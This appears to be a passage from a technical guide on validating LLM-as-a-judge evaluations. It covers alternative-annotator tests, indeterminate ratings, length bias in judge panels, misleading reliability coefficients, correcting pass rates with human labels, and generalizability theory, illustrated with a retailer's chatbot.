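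Suppose that on 100 replies the judge agrees better with the other raters on 14, Ana agrees better on 16, and they tie on 70. The judge's share is .84 and Ana's is .86. With a margin of .15, the paired t-test gives a p-value of about .01, so the judge wins against Ana despite doing slightly worse. With a margin of .1, the p-value is about .07 and the judge loses. Passing means that the judge is unlikely to be worse by more than the margin, so any report of a pass should include the margin and the reason for choosing it.

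Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. With some version of the prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the source of the early claims that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Success also depended on the criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

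The test rewards agreement with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer, and that this judge does at least as well as every person on every item, even if the minority was right. To rank judges, they recommend the average share of items on which a judge does at least as well as a person, but this measure can also mislead. On a set of news summaries, one small model had the highest average share (.62) although its scores had a correlation of only .12 with people's. GPT-4o had a lower share (.48) but a higher correlation (.54). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of scores.

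The result also depends on the choice of human raters, because a judge can pass by beating careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agree and to use a margin below .1 if they agree poorly. If the raters disagree because the task is subjective, however, the judge will probably fail, since there is no stable answer for it to match.

The same three researchers and others have since proposed a version for datasets in which different people grade different items (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026, *AltRA-Test*). It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a margin. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, measured as one minus alpha. The judge may therefore lower a human alpha of .60 by up to .04 and one of .20 by up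 to .08.

Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed when the judge reasoned step by step. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues checked the test on photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But the margin grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass when people's alpha is below .1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least .2.

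### An application to German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, applied the 2025 test to exam answers. Five blind reviewers took part, with three grading each of 45 answers. With a margin of .15, two of six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed the test on answers written by people. Each beat three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of .60.

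That is weak evidence, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the relevant answers and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from .15 to .95. Its winning rate was zero on answers written by language models, and the other five judges also did worse on those. The retailer wants to grade a chatbot, so it should test its judges on the chatbot's replies rather than on replies by its staff.

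Nagl and colleagues also ran a variant that used each task author's grade as the reference. They raised the margin to .2, which makes the test easier to pass, although they called this stricter because the author is an expert.

They also report that GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the reviewers' own scores for an answer spanned 23.9 points. They conclude that the judge falls within the range of human disagreement. But the distance from an average is naturally smaller than the distance between the highest and lowest of three scores. A matched comparison would measure how far each reviewer is from the average of the other two. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a span of 23.9 implies that this distance is about 14 points. The judge's 10.8 is still smaller, so the fairer comparison supports the original conclusion here.

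### When several ratings are defensible

All these methods treat other people's ratings as the target, but some items may have more than one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when this is the case, whether because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle.

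The usual form of question, forced choice, hides this by making each person pick one answer. Suppose ten people grade a curt but correct reply, and three choose "acceptable" and seven "unacceptable". Two very different situations could produce this result:

| What people consider reasonable | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "acceptable" | 3 | 2 |
| Only "unacceptable" | 7 | 2 |
| Either verdict | 0 | 6 |
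| Forced to choose "acceptable" | 3 | 3 |
| Would accept a verdict of "acceptable" | 3 | 8 |

In situation B, five of the six people who could accept either verdict choose "unacceptable", perhaps out of caution. A judge that answers "acceptable" disagrees with the majority in both situations, but in situation B, eight of the ten people would consider its answer reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend response-set elicitation, which asks people to select every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the team could get the same information by adding a "could go either way" option and telling people to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. One extra option isn't enough on a scale from 1 to 5, because there are 31 possible sets of reasonable scores.

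They describe the observed forced choices with the formula

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives, for each possible set of answers, the share of people whose considered view is that set. E contains the probabilities that someone reports a different set by mistake, for example through inattention. F contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a reported set, and O gives the resulting shares of forced choices. Both situations in the table produce the same O, so O alone can't determine θ. The team needs some response sets to estimate how people choose when they consider both answers reasonable. The model assumes that everyone has the same error rates and chooses from a set in the same way, which won't be exactly true.

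Making raters choose one answer for ambiguous items can change which judge a team selects. A judge may seem poor because it handles those items differently from the raters, while another seems better because it matches their choices, even though it makes more mistakes on clear items. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of texts. Standard validation selected a judge that did 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for indeterminacy. This was the largest loss in their study, and it comes from one dataset.

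### Disagreement as error and as information

Omar and colleagues treat most variation between people as noise. They argue that training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so the useful part of the ratings is what people have in common. On this view, a judge improves a panel if it makes the panel more consistent. In their data, 49 of the 71 judges that passed raised the panel's agreement.

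He and colleagues think that subjective criteria may have no single true rating, and they call treating the pooled rating as correct the "ground-truth illusion". For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues also want methods that treat disagreement as a feature. If the aim is to represent a range of opinions, a judge that raises agreement may hide some of them. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters. A judge that shared the larger group's views usually passed their test, while one that shared the smaller group's views rarely passed when the larger group dominated. For such cases, they suggest testing each group separately or failing judges that raise agreement too much.

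The two positions conflict less if the team applies them to different criteria. Whether a customer has 14 or 30 days to return a coat is a matter of fact, so if Ana and Ben disagree, one of them is wrong. Whether a curt reply is polite may depend on the customer, and averaging the ratings would hide that. Law exams combine both problems. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Some of those differences may reflect defensible legal opinions, but a strict grader can still fail a student whom another grader would pass. The team can ask Ana and Ben to explain a sample of their disagreements. If one of them changes their mind after seeing the company's records, the disagreement came from an error.

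### Single replies and system averages

A judge that often disagrees with people about single replies may still agree with them about which chatbot is better, because many disagreements cancel out in an average. Suppose differences between chatbots account for 10% of the variance in single ratings, and the rest is noise, with the judge's noise independent of the person's. Their ratings of single replies then correlate at .10. If both grade 100 replies from each chatbot, the correlation between their averages is .1/(.1 + .9/100) = .92.

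Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300, on five traits such as verbosity and caution. People agreed poorly about single responses, with intraclass correlations of .18 to .43. When ratings were averaged for each model, the correlation between people and judges was .51 on average, ranging from .25 for deference to .63 for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement among people and the second measures agreement between people and judges. But they show that averages can contain a usable signal even when single ratings are noisy.

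The correlations are moderate partly because the human averages were noisy. Each model's average rested on a median of 37 ratings, and Contreras estimated the reliability of these averages at .31 to .62. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for this noise, raising the correlation from .63 to .80 for guardedness and from .25 to .45 for deference. More human ratings would therefore raise the correlations, but people and judges probably still wouldn't agree closely on deference.

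*BenGER* gives a stronger example of stable averages, though only among judges. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with each of five other judges, and the rank correlations with GPT-5.4-mini's ranking were .92 to .97. The systems were easier to rank because their average scores ranged widely, from 38 to 69 out of 100 on the exam tasks written for the benchmark. Two versions of the retailer's chatbot would probably score much closer together.

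Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that favours one model. In Contreras's study, the judges' average ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the number of words in a model's responses, compared with .44 for people's ratings. If one model writes longer responses and length affects a judge's ratings more than people's, grading more responses will only make the wrong result look more certain. Researchers can correct a judge's average with a smaller set of human ratings, but those ratings have to cover every model in the comparison, since the bias may differ between them.

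## Checking whether appraisers that agree are also right

Averaging over more replies does not remove a judge's bias, and neither does averaging over more judges if they all share it. Two judges that are each right on 80% of replies will agree on 68% of them if their mistakes are independent. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every reply but still be right on only 80%.

Overlapping training texts are only one cause of shared mistakes. X and Y may both be unaware of the retailer's rule on late returns, or may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. People can share faults too, for example if the same supervisor trained Ana and Ben. Agreement coefficients don't reveal such faults, just as repeated requests didn't reveal which judges favoured answers because of their position. The team therefore needs evidence from outside the panel.

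### A panel that rewards length

Kishore built a shared fault into simulated data to see which checks would find it. The data represent 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three people and a panel of three models scored each request from 0 to 5. Each model scored each request once with each of four prompt wordings, and the panel's score is the average of those 12 scores.

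| Comparison of panel and people | Result | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average human score | .88 | at least .70 |
| Weighted kappa with each person, averaged | .72 | at least .70 |
| Kappa between people, minus kappa between panel and people | −.09 | at most .10 |
| Difference in average score, in standard deviations | .01 | at most .15 either way |

The panel meets every benchmark, but two of the results need some caution. Kishore shifted the models' scores so their average would match the people's, which explains the .01. The −.09 comes from comparing an average of twelve scores with single human raters, and averaging gives the panel an advantage.

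Kishore then subtracted the average human score for each request from the panel's score and regressed the difference on the request's length. For every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation), the panel's score rose by .23 points more than the human average, with a 95% interval from .15 to .32. Between two requests 19 words apart, that is almost half a point on a five-point range.

The benchmarks didn't reveal this length bias because the people also tended to score longer requests higher. Length correlated at .38 with their scores and at .56 with the panel's, so the bias often moved scores in the same direction as quality. Every model had the bias under every wording, which also made the panel look more consistent.

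The regression can mislead if the panel spreads its scores more widely than people do, because a panel that merely exaggerated the human scores would also give longer requests a larger advantage. Here, the reported variances imply that the panel's scores were about 8% more spread out, which would produce a slope of only .03. Kishore suggests adding the average human score to the regression to guard against this, but three people's average is a noisy measure of quality, so length can still partly predict the differences in quality that the average missed. With these figures, even an unbiased judge would show a slope of about .06. Kishore's other suggestion, a model that treats quality as an unobserved variable, can avoid both errors.

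The check also finds only faults that the judges have and the human raters lack. If Ana and Ben overrate long replies too, part of the bias disappears from the difference. The check covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and a straight line would miss a panel that penalises both very short and very long replies. The slope doesn't identify the cause either, since longer requests may contain more apologies and the models may be responding to those.

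Kishore lists three remedies: telling the judges to ignore length, calibrating their scores against a sample of human ratings, and controlling for length in the later analysis. The team has to run the checks again after applying any of them.

### Why the judges' own verdicts cannot reveal the bias

A team without human ratings might try to estimate the length bias from the judges' choices alone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work for pairwise grading when each answer has one fixed length. Apart from a term for position, the standard model makes the chance that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depend on

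(θₐ − θᵦ) + c(xₐ − xᵦ)

where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length and c is the judge's preference for length. If c falls by 1 and every θ rises by its answer's x, the sum stays the same. The longer answers may be better, or the judge may simply like length, and the verdicts would be identical either way. Xu and colleagues varied c in 48 sets of real comparisons, and the fit to the data never changed. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, and they provided no more information about c.

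Statistical corrections still produce a number because they assume that length and quality are unrelated. In one test, Xu and colleagues made this assumption true by adding authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to randomly chosen answers. For five of the cheaper judges, the correction raised the share of the five best answers they identified by 20 to 32 percentage points. On real news summaries, where people scored longer ones higher, the same kind of correction lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

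Their most useful remedy is to compare a short and a long version of the same answer. If the two are equally good, any preference between them must come from length or position. The retailer could take twenty saved replies, add a sentence to each that sounds helpful but contains nothing new, and grade both versions. This needs no human ratings, provided the added sentence doesn't change the quality.

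The effect of padding depends on the kind of padding and on the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every such pair, but judges penalised obvious filler. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 found all five of the best answers without any correction, though Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on only one set of answers and GPT-5.1 on only three.

### Computing the statistic on gold labels too

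Some teams use a statistic from educational testing to assess a judge without human ratings. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, applies when a judge marks each reply against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. It measures internal consistency, meaning how far replies that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σp(1 − p)/V]

K is the number of criteria, p is the share of replies that meet a given criterion, and V is the variance of the replies' total scores. Suppose the retailer has three criteria and half of the replies meet each one. The sum Σp(1 − p) is .75. If the criteria are unrelated, V is also .75 and KR-20 is 0. If every reply meets either all three or none, V is 2.25 and KR-20 is 1.

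A judge that never makes a mistake would get 0 on the first set of replies and 1 on the second. A judge that marked every criterion "yes" for long replies and "no" for short ones would also get 1. So the coefficient doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated the problem with 210 constructed answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu chose which ones to put in each answer, so the gold labels contain no rating errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned readable verdicts for 180 of the answers and was wrong about 4.72% of the individual facts. KR-20 was .5223 on Haiku's verdicts and .5231 on the gold labels.

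The two values are nearly identical partly by coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about .47, but Haiku's errors clustered within answers and questions, which brought it back up. With only 13 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −.07 to .07.

Zhu found more general evidence in simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from .01, when every answer had the same chance of containing each fact, to .68, when the answers differed most. When Zhu doubled the error rate from 10% to 20% but also used a more varied set of answers, KR-20 barely changed (.451 and .457).

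Zhu therefore recommends also computing any such statistic on the gold labels, which gives the value a perfect judge would get on the same items. Zhu applied this test to two other statistics, with a pass mark of five facts. The dependability index compares scores' distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's pass or fail result matches the one it would deserve on a wider set of possible facts.

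| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that match gold | .928 | 1.000 |

Haiku does better than a perfect judge on two of the first three statistics. These statistics are suitable for answering questions about the checklist, such as whether an answer would still pass if the examiner had chosen other facts. Only the last row measures the judge's accuracy, and it leaves out the 30 answers with unreadable verdicts. Counting those as errors lowers the accuracy from .928 to .795.

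A team with gold labels could measure accuracy directly, so the test is most useful for interpreting a coefficient in someone else's report. For example, Zhu objects to the rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that reliability below .7 suggests a model can't serve as a judge. That coefficient also depends on how much the graded samples differ.

Gold labels also show where a judge goes wrong. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present and 0.1% of the present facts as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could rewrite those five.

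### Using models to settle a dispute between human studies

Human studies that contradict each other are a problem if human ratings are the standard for checking models. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) asked whether models could settle such disputes. They took three published evaluations of systems that write text. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation as exactly as possible, and one confirmed the original results while the other contradicted them.

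Huidrom and Belz gave groups of three or four models the same task as the human raters, then averaged the ratings for each system. These are the correlations between the resulting system scores:

| What the raters judged | Systems | Original and contradictory repeat | Models and original | Models and contradictory repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-check explanations | 3 | −.54 | .84 to .99 | −.66 to .01 |
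| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | .01 | .89 to .97 | −.15 to .06 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | −.57 | .96 to .98 | −.63 to −.55 |
| Lack of repetition in the same reports | 5 | −.62 | .98 to .99 | −.62 to −.48 |
| Grammar of the same reports | 5 | −.42 | .70 to .83 | .13 to .36 |

They conclude that the contradictory repeats are probably wrong. To draw this inference elsewhere, they say, several different models must agree strongly with each other and with one human study, and disagree strongly with the other. The ratings of grammar don't clearly meet the last condition.

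These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With only three systems, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores correlate at .84 or higher about 18% of the time. The seven "systems" in the meeting study include summaries written by people, which the original raters and all the models scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, the published scores give correlations of only .21 to .57 between the models and the original study. The contradictory repeat still has lower correlations, none above .13, but the models no longer agree strongly with the original. The models' agreement with one another was also partly inevitable, because each of the nine groups in that study combined four of the same six models, so any two groups shared at least two.

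Whether the inference is sound depends on what caused the dispute. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error in one repeat detached the scores from the texts, and that another reversed their signs. Models that grade the original texts afresh are unlikely to reproduce such errors, so their agreement with the other studies is good evidence. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, reports flaws in every experiment selected for repetition, including researchers loading the wrong systems' outputs. Those flaws were in original studies, so when a repeat disagrees with the original, the original may be the faulty one.

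Agreement with models is much weaker evidence that one group of raters is right if the two groups judged by different criteria. Suppose the raters in study A preferred fluent summaries, while those in study B checked the facts and gave fluent but false summaries low scores. Models that also reward fluency would agree with the raters in A, even if those in B were right.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right, and the models choose A 90% of the time when A is right. If they choose A only 10% of the time when B is right, their choice of A raises the probability that A is right from 50% to 90%. If a shared bias toward fluency makes them choose A 60% of the time when B is right, the probability rises to only 60%. Adding more models with the same bias would hardly help.

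When the models agree with one study, the best next step is to audit the other. If Ana and an outside agency ranked two chatbots in opposite order, the retailer could check that each score belongs to the right reply and that high scores mean the same thing in both files. If the files are sound, the team should read some of the replies that the two studies scored differently. The models' agreement with one study can't establish which set of preferences the retailer ought to adopt.

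### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that a judge that matches the gold labels 90% of the time can still give a pass rate that is up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. If the judge overrates the weaker of two chatbots by 10 points and underrates the stronger one by 10, it can reverse their order even when their true pass rates differ by almost 20 points.

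The team therefore needs to measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable replies that it fails. Suppose these are .95 and .85. The judge then wrongly passes 15% of unacceptable replies. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relation between the true pass rate and the observed one:

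observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 70% of replies, the corrected rate is (.70 − .15)/.80 = .69. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In every 100 replies, the judge wrongly passes about five and wrongly fails about three. If a worse chatbot had a true pass rate of .30, the same judge would pass 39% of its replies.

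The divisor, .80 here, is called Youden's J. The differences the judge measures between chatbots are J times the true differences, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, or .90 here, so it gives the same information as J on a different scale. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it doesn't depend on what share of the labelled replies are acceptable.

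Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, this method picked the judge that ranked systems best, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for random noise, which undermines one of their examples. In that example, judge A detects 25% of the cases of some behaviour and gives false alarms on 2.5% of the other responses, while judge B detects 20% and gives no false alarms. A has the higher balanced accuracy, at .61 against .60.

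But suppose the team wants to tell apart two systems that show the behaviour in 20% and 25% of responses, with 1,000 responses from each. The measured difference would average 1.1 percentage points with A (standard error 1.2) and 1.0 with B (standard error 0.9). B is the better choice here because the difference is larger relative to its standard error. Balanced accuracy is a good default, but a team that knows roughly how common the behaviour is should also make this calculation.

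The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the team labels 60 random replies and 19 of them are unacceptable, specificity is estimated from those 19 alone, with a standard error of about .08. Raising specificity by that amount changes the corrected rate from .69 to .72, and lowering it by the same amount changes the rate to .65. Collot and colleagues also warn that a judge may favour answers from its own model family, which is another reason to label replies from every chatbot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in the estimate, and has a version for judges that are more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.

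### Combining many judge ratings with a few human ones

A simpler correction avoids estimating the two error rates. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 replies and passes 1,400, or 70%. The team picks 200 of the 2,000 at random for Ana to grade. The judge passed 142 of these and Ana passed 138, so the judge's pass rate was two points too high on this sample. Subtracting two points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 68%. The general method, which Dorner and colleagues call prediction-powered inference, also works for scores on a scale.

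Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies this idea to the whole evaluation through two-stage sampling. The judge grades every reply, then people grade a random sample of them. The human ratings contribute to the final estimate, whereas many teams use them once to approve a judge and then discard them. Because the team sets each reply's chance of going to a person, the estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, though it is less precise. Choosing replies because they look odd would remove that guarantee.

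Kim's formula for the precision of the estimate can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings that the team needs:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

N is the number of replies that the judge grades, and n* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is .70. The team needs 65 human ratings if it has 2,000 judge ratings, and about 92 if it has 400. Adding more judge ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60.

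If the judge predicts human ratings better for some kinds of reply, people should grade more of the others. Kim gives an example with two kinds of reply, 500 items of each, and R² values of .8 and .3. The best division takes 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is modest.

R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the team will collect too few human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

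### The limit on how many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no ratings and a random sample, no unbiased method can use fewer than n*(1 − R²) human labels. They also show that R² is at most .5 when the judge's agreement with gold is at least 50% but no higher than the pass rate of the system it grades. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many replies it grades.

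The judge with a sensitivity of .95 and a specificity of .85 shows how this happens as a chatbot improves:

| | Chatbot with 69% acceptable replies | Chatbot with 95% acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with gold | .92 | .945 |
| R² | .65 | .37 |
| Fewest human labels that match 200 without a judge | 69 | 126 |

The judge agrees with the gold labels more often on the better chatbot but saves fewer human labels there. Only 50 of every 1,000 replies from that chatbot are unacceptable. The judge correctly fails about 42 of them, but it also fails about 48 good ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

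In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no judgments saved more than half of the labels only when leading models graded a much weaker one. The models are old, but the proof also applies to newer ones. The limit of one half doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the system it grades. The retailer may be able to avoid the limit by giving the judge the customer's order and the returns policy. In one experiment, using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no judgments saved somewhat more labels.

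All of these calculations treat the human ratings as correct. Kim's method doesn't deal with unreliable raters, and the correction moves the judge's pass rate toward the one Ana would have given. If Ana and the judge both pass courteous replies that state the wrong deadline, their verdicts match, so the correction leaves the error in place. For questions of fact, the team should have Ana check the company's records before she grades.

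## Finding out where disagreement comes from

The team can't learn why its appraisers disagreed by correcting the pass rate, and the right remedy depends on the reason. If Y is a point harsher than X on every reply, the team can add a point to Y's scores, but that won't help if X and Y disagree about which replies are better. Averaging over several prompt wordings helps when a judge's scores depend on the wording, while repeating the same prompt helps only with random noise. Kappa and alpha combine the effects of all these causes into one number.

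Generalizability theory separates the sources of disagreement. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963, and language testers have long used it to work out how much a mark depends on the examiner, the task or the occasion. In the theory, a "facet" is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge, the framing or the repeat.

### A rating as a sum of effects

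Suppose X and Y score three replies from 1 to 5:

| | X | Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Reply B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reply C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Y's score for reply C has four parts. The overall average is 3. Reply C's average is half a point below that, and Y's average is a point below it, which together predict a score of 1.5. Y gave 2, so the remaining half point is Y's particular reaction to reply C.

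Suppose judge Y gives replies A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 2, which average two points lower than judge X's scores. This difference in averages reflects Y's greater severity. Adding two points to each of Y's scores would turn them into 5, 3 and 4 and make the averages equal, but Y would still rank C above B, while X ranks B above C. Statisticians call this difference in how judges react to particular replies an interaction between item and judge.

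With framings and repeats included, the model is

rating = overall average + item + judge + framing + (item × judge) + (item × framing) + (judge × framing) + (item × judge × framing) + repeat

The × marks an interaction rather than a multiplication. Each effect varies from rating to rating, and its variance is called a variance component. If all judges were equally harsh, the judge component would be zero. A linear mixed model, which most statistical software can fit, estimates the components from a crossed set of ratings. It accounts for the small chance differences between judges' averages that would appear even if the judges were equally harsh.

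Kishore illustrates the method with the simulated requests from learners of English, using all five ratings that each judge gave under each of the four framings.

| Source | What a large component means | Variance | Share | 95% interval for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Some requests score higher with every judge and wording | 1.089 | 67.5% | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Judge | Some judges are harsher | 0.077 | 4.8% | 0.020 to 4.136 |
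| Framing | Some wordings lower all scores | 0.053 | 3.3% | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Item × judge | Judges order the requests differently | 0.154 | 9.5% | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Item × framing | Wordings change the order of the requests | 0.052 | 3.2% | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Judge × framing | A wording makes some judges harsher than others | 0.009 | 0.5% | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Item × judge × framing | A judge's reaction to a request depends on the wording | 0.072 | 4.5% | 0.064 to 0.083 |
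| Repeat | The same judge and wording give different scores | 0.108 | 6.7% | 0.104 to 0.112 |

The largest source of error is disagreement between judges about which requests are better. It matters about twice as much as their differences in severity. These data are simulated, so real judges may show a different pattern.

The item component includes everything that raises a request's score across all the judges, including their shared preference for length. This is partly why it is larger than the simulated human raters' item component (0.871).

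### Two coefficients

The components fall into three groups. The item component is the signal. The interactions that involve items, together with the repeat component, can change the order of the items. The judge, framing and judge × framing components move all the items up or down together. Two coefficients use these groups:

generalizability coefficient = V(items) / [V(items) + V(order)]

dependability coefficient = V(items) / [V(items) + V(order) + V(level)]

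They extend both versions of the intraclass correlation to several facets at once. The consistency version suits rankings, and the absolute agreement version suits fixed cut-offs.

For a single rating in Kishore's data, the coefficient depends on which conditions the team allows to change:

| What may change from one rating to the next | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Only the repeat | 1.367 / 1.475 | .93 |
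| Repeat and wording | 1.243 / 1.475 | .84 |
| Repeat, wording and judge | 1.089 / 1.475 | .74 |
| The same, when the level of the scores also matters | 1.089 / 1.614 | .67 |

The first three rows have the same denominator, the item component plus everything that can change the order (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 1.475), but they differ in what counts as signal. If one judge grades a request five times under one wording, its particular reactions to that request recur every time and look like real differences between requests. The apparent signal is 1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 = 1.367, and only the repeat component counts as error. A different but equally good judge and wording would not produce the same reactions, so the signal is only 1.089 for a claim that covers other judges and wordings.

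The .93 in the first row matches the typical agreement between repeats that Kishore measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The .93 describes only one judge with one prompt.

A single simulated human rater had a generalizability coefficient of .69, slightly below the judge's .74. Part of the judge's signal comes from rewarding length, so its higher coefficient doesn't make it a better rater.

### Are these the judges, or a sample of judges?

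Before calculating anything, the team has to decide which conditions it regards as interchangeable. Brennan (2025) calls these the universe of admissible observations in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module built around a writing test. The universe of generalization is the set of conditions the final scores should hold for, and it can be narrower.

The choice between random and fixed matters most for judges. Judges are random if the team regards them as a sample of all the judges it could reasonably have used, and fixed if it regards these particular judges as its measuring instrument. When judges are fixed, the item × judge component no longer counts as error, because the panel's shared reaction to a reply is part of what the team wants to measure.

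For scores averaged over all three judges and four framings, with one repeat, Kishore gets a generalizability coefficient of .93 when treating the judges as random and .98 when treating them as fixed. Dependability rises from .90 to .96. Both sets of figures come from the same ratings, but only the lower ones support the claim that other capable judges would score the requests similarly. The higher ones show only that this panel would likely give similar scores again.

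If the retailer plans to use X and Y every month, it can treat them as fixed. It no longer can once a developer replaces X with a new version. It is usually better to treat framings as random, because the team could easily have written others and isn't interested in those specific ones.

### When the result is an average

The retailer's managers may care less about single replies than about the chatbot's overall pass rate. Differences between items, which are the signal in Kishore's analysis, then count as error, because another sample of replies would have given a different pass rate.

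*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts generalizability theory to LLM evaluation and calls the result total evaluation error. One application uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three judges graded 141 responses from four chatbots under five wordings of the evaluation prompt, with eight repeats, and rated about 94% of the responses safe.

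Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and the item × judge interaction for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a category of hazard contributed 20.8%. Noise between repeats was large for single responses but contributed less than 0.5% here, because averaging over so many ratings nearly eliminates it. These shares therefore can't be compared directly with Kishore's, which describe single ratings.

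The wording alone also contributed less than 0.5%, but it still matters because judge × framing contributed 12.4%. Suppose version 2 lowers judge X's pass rate by six points and raises judge Y's by six. The average over both judges stays the same, so the framing component is zero, but a team that uses only X would see the full six-point drop.

A single bad prompt wording can account for most of the measured variance. In another application, Messing gave models multiple-choice questions under several wordings. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model had chosen one. Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average when that wording was excluded, but would have accounted for 70% if it had been included and the cut-off answers marked wrong.

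### Why more items can make an interval worse

Most evaluations calculate standard errors only from the spread between items. Messing found that these standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the safety application and in another on political ideology.

Grading more items makes this problem worse. Suppose X under version 1 passes 75% of replies, while the average over all the judges and wordings the team considers acceptable is 70%. With 100 replies, the usual 95% interval around X's figure runs from about 67% to 83%, which includes 70%. With 2,000 replies, it narrows to between 73% and 77% and excludes 70%. Adding replies makes the estimate of X's own pass rate more precise but doesn't reduce the five-point gap between that rate and the average.

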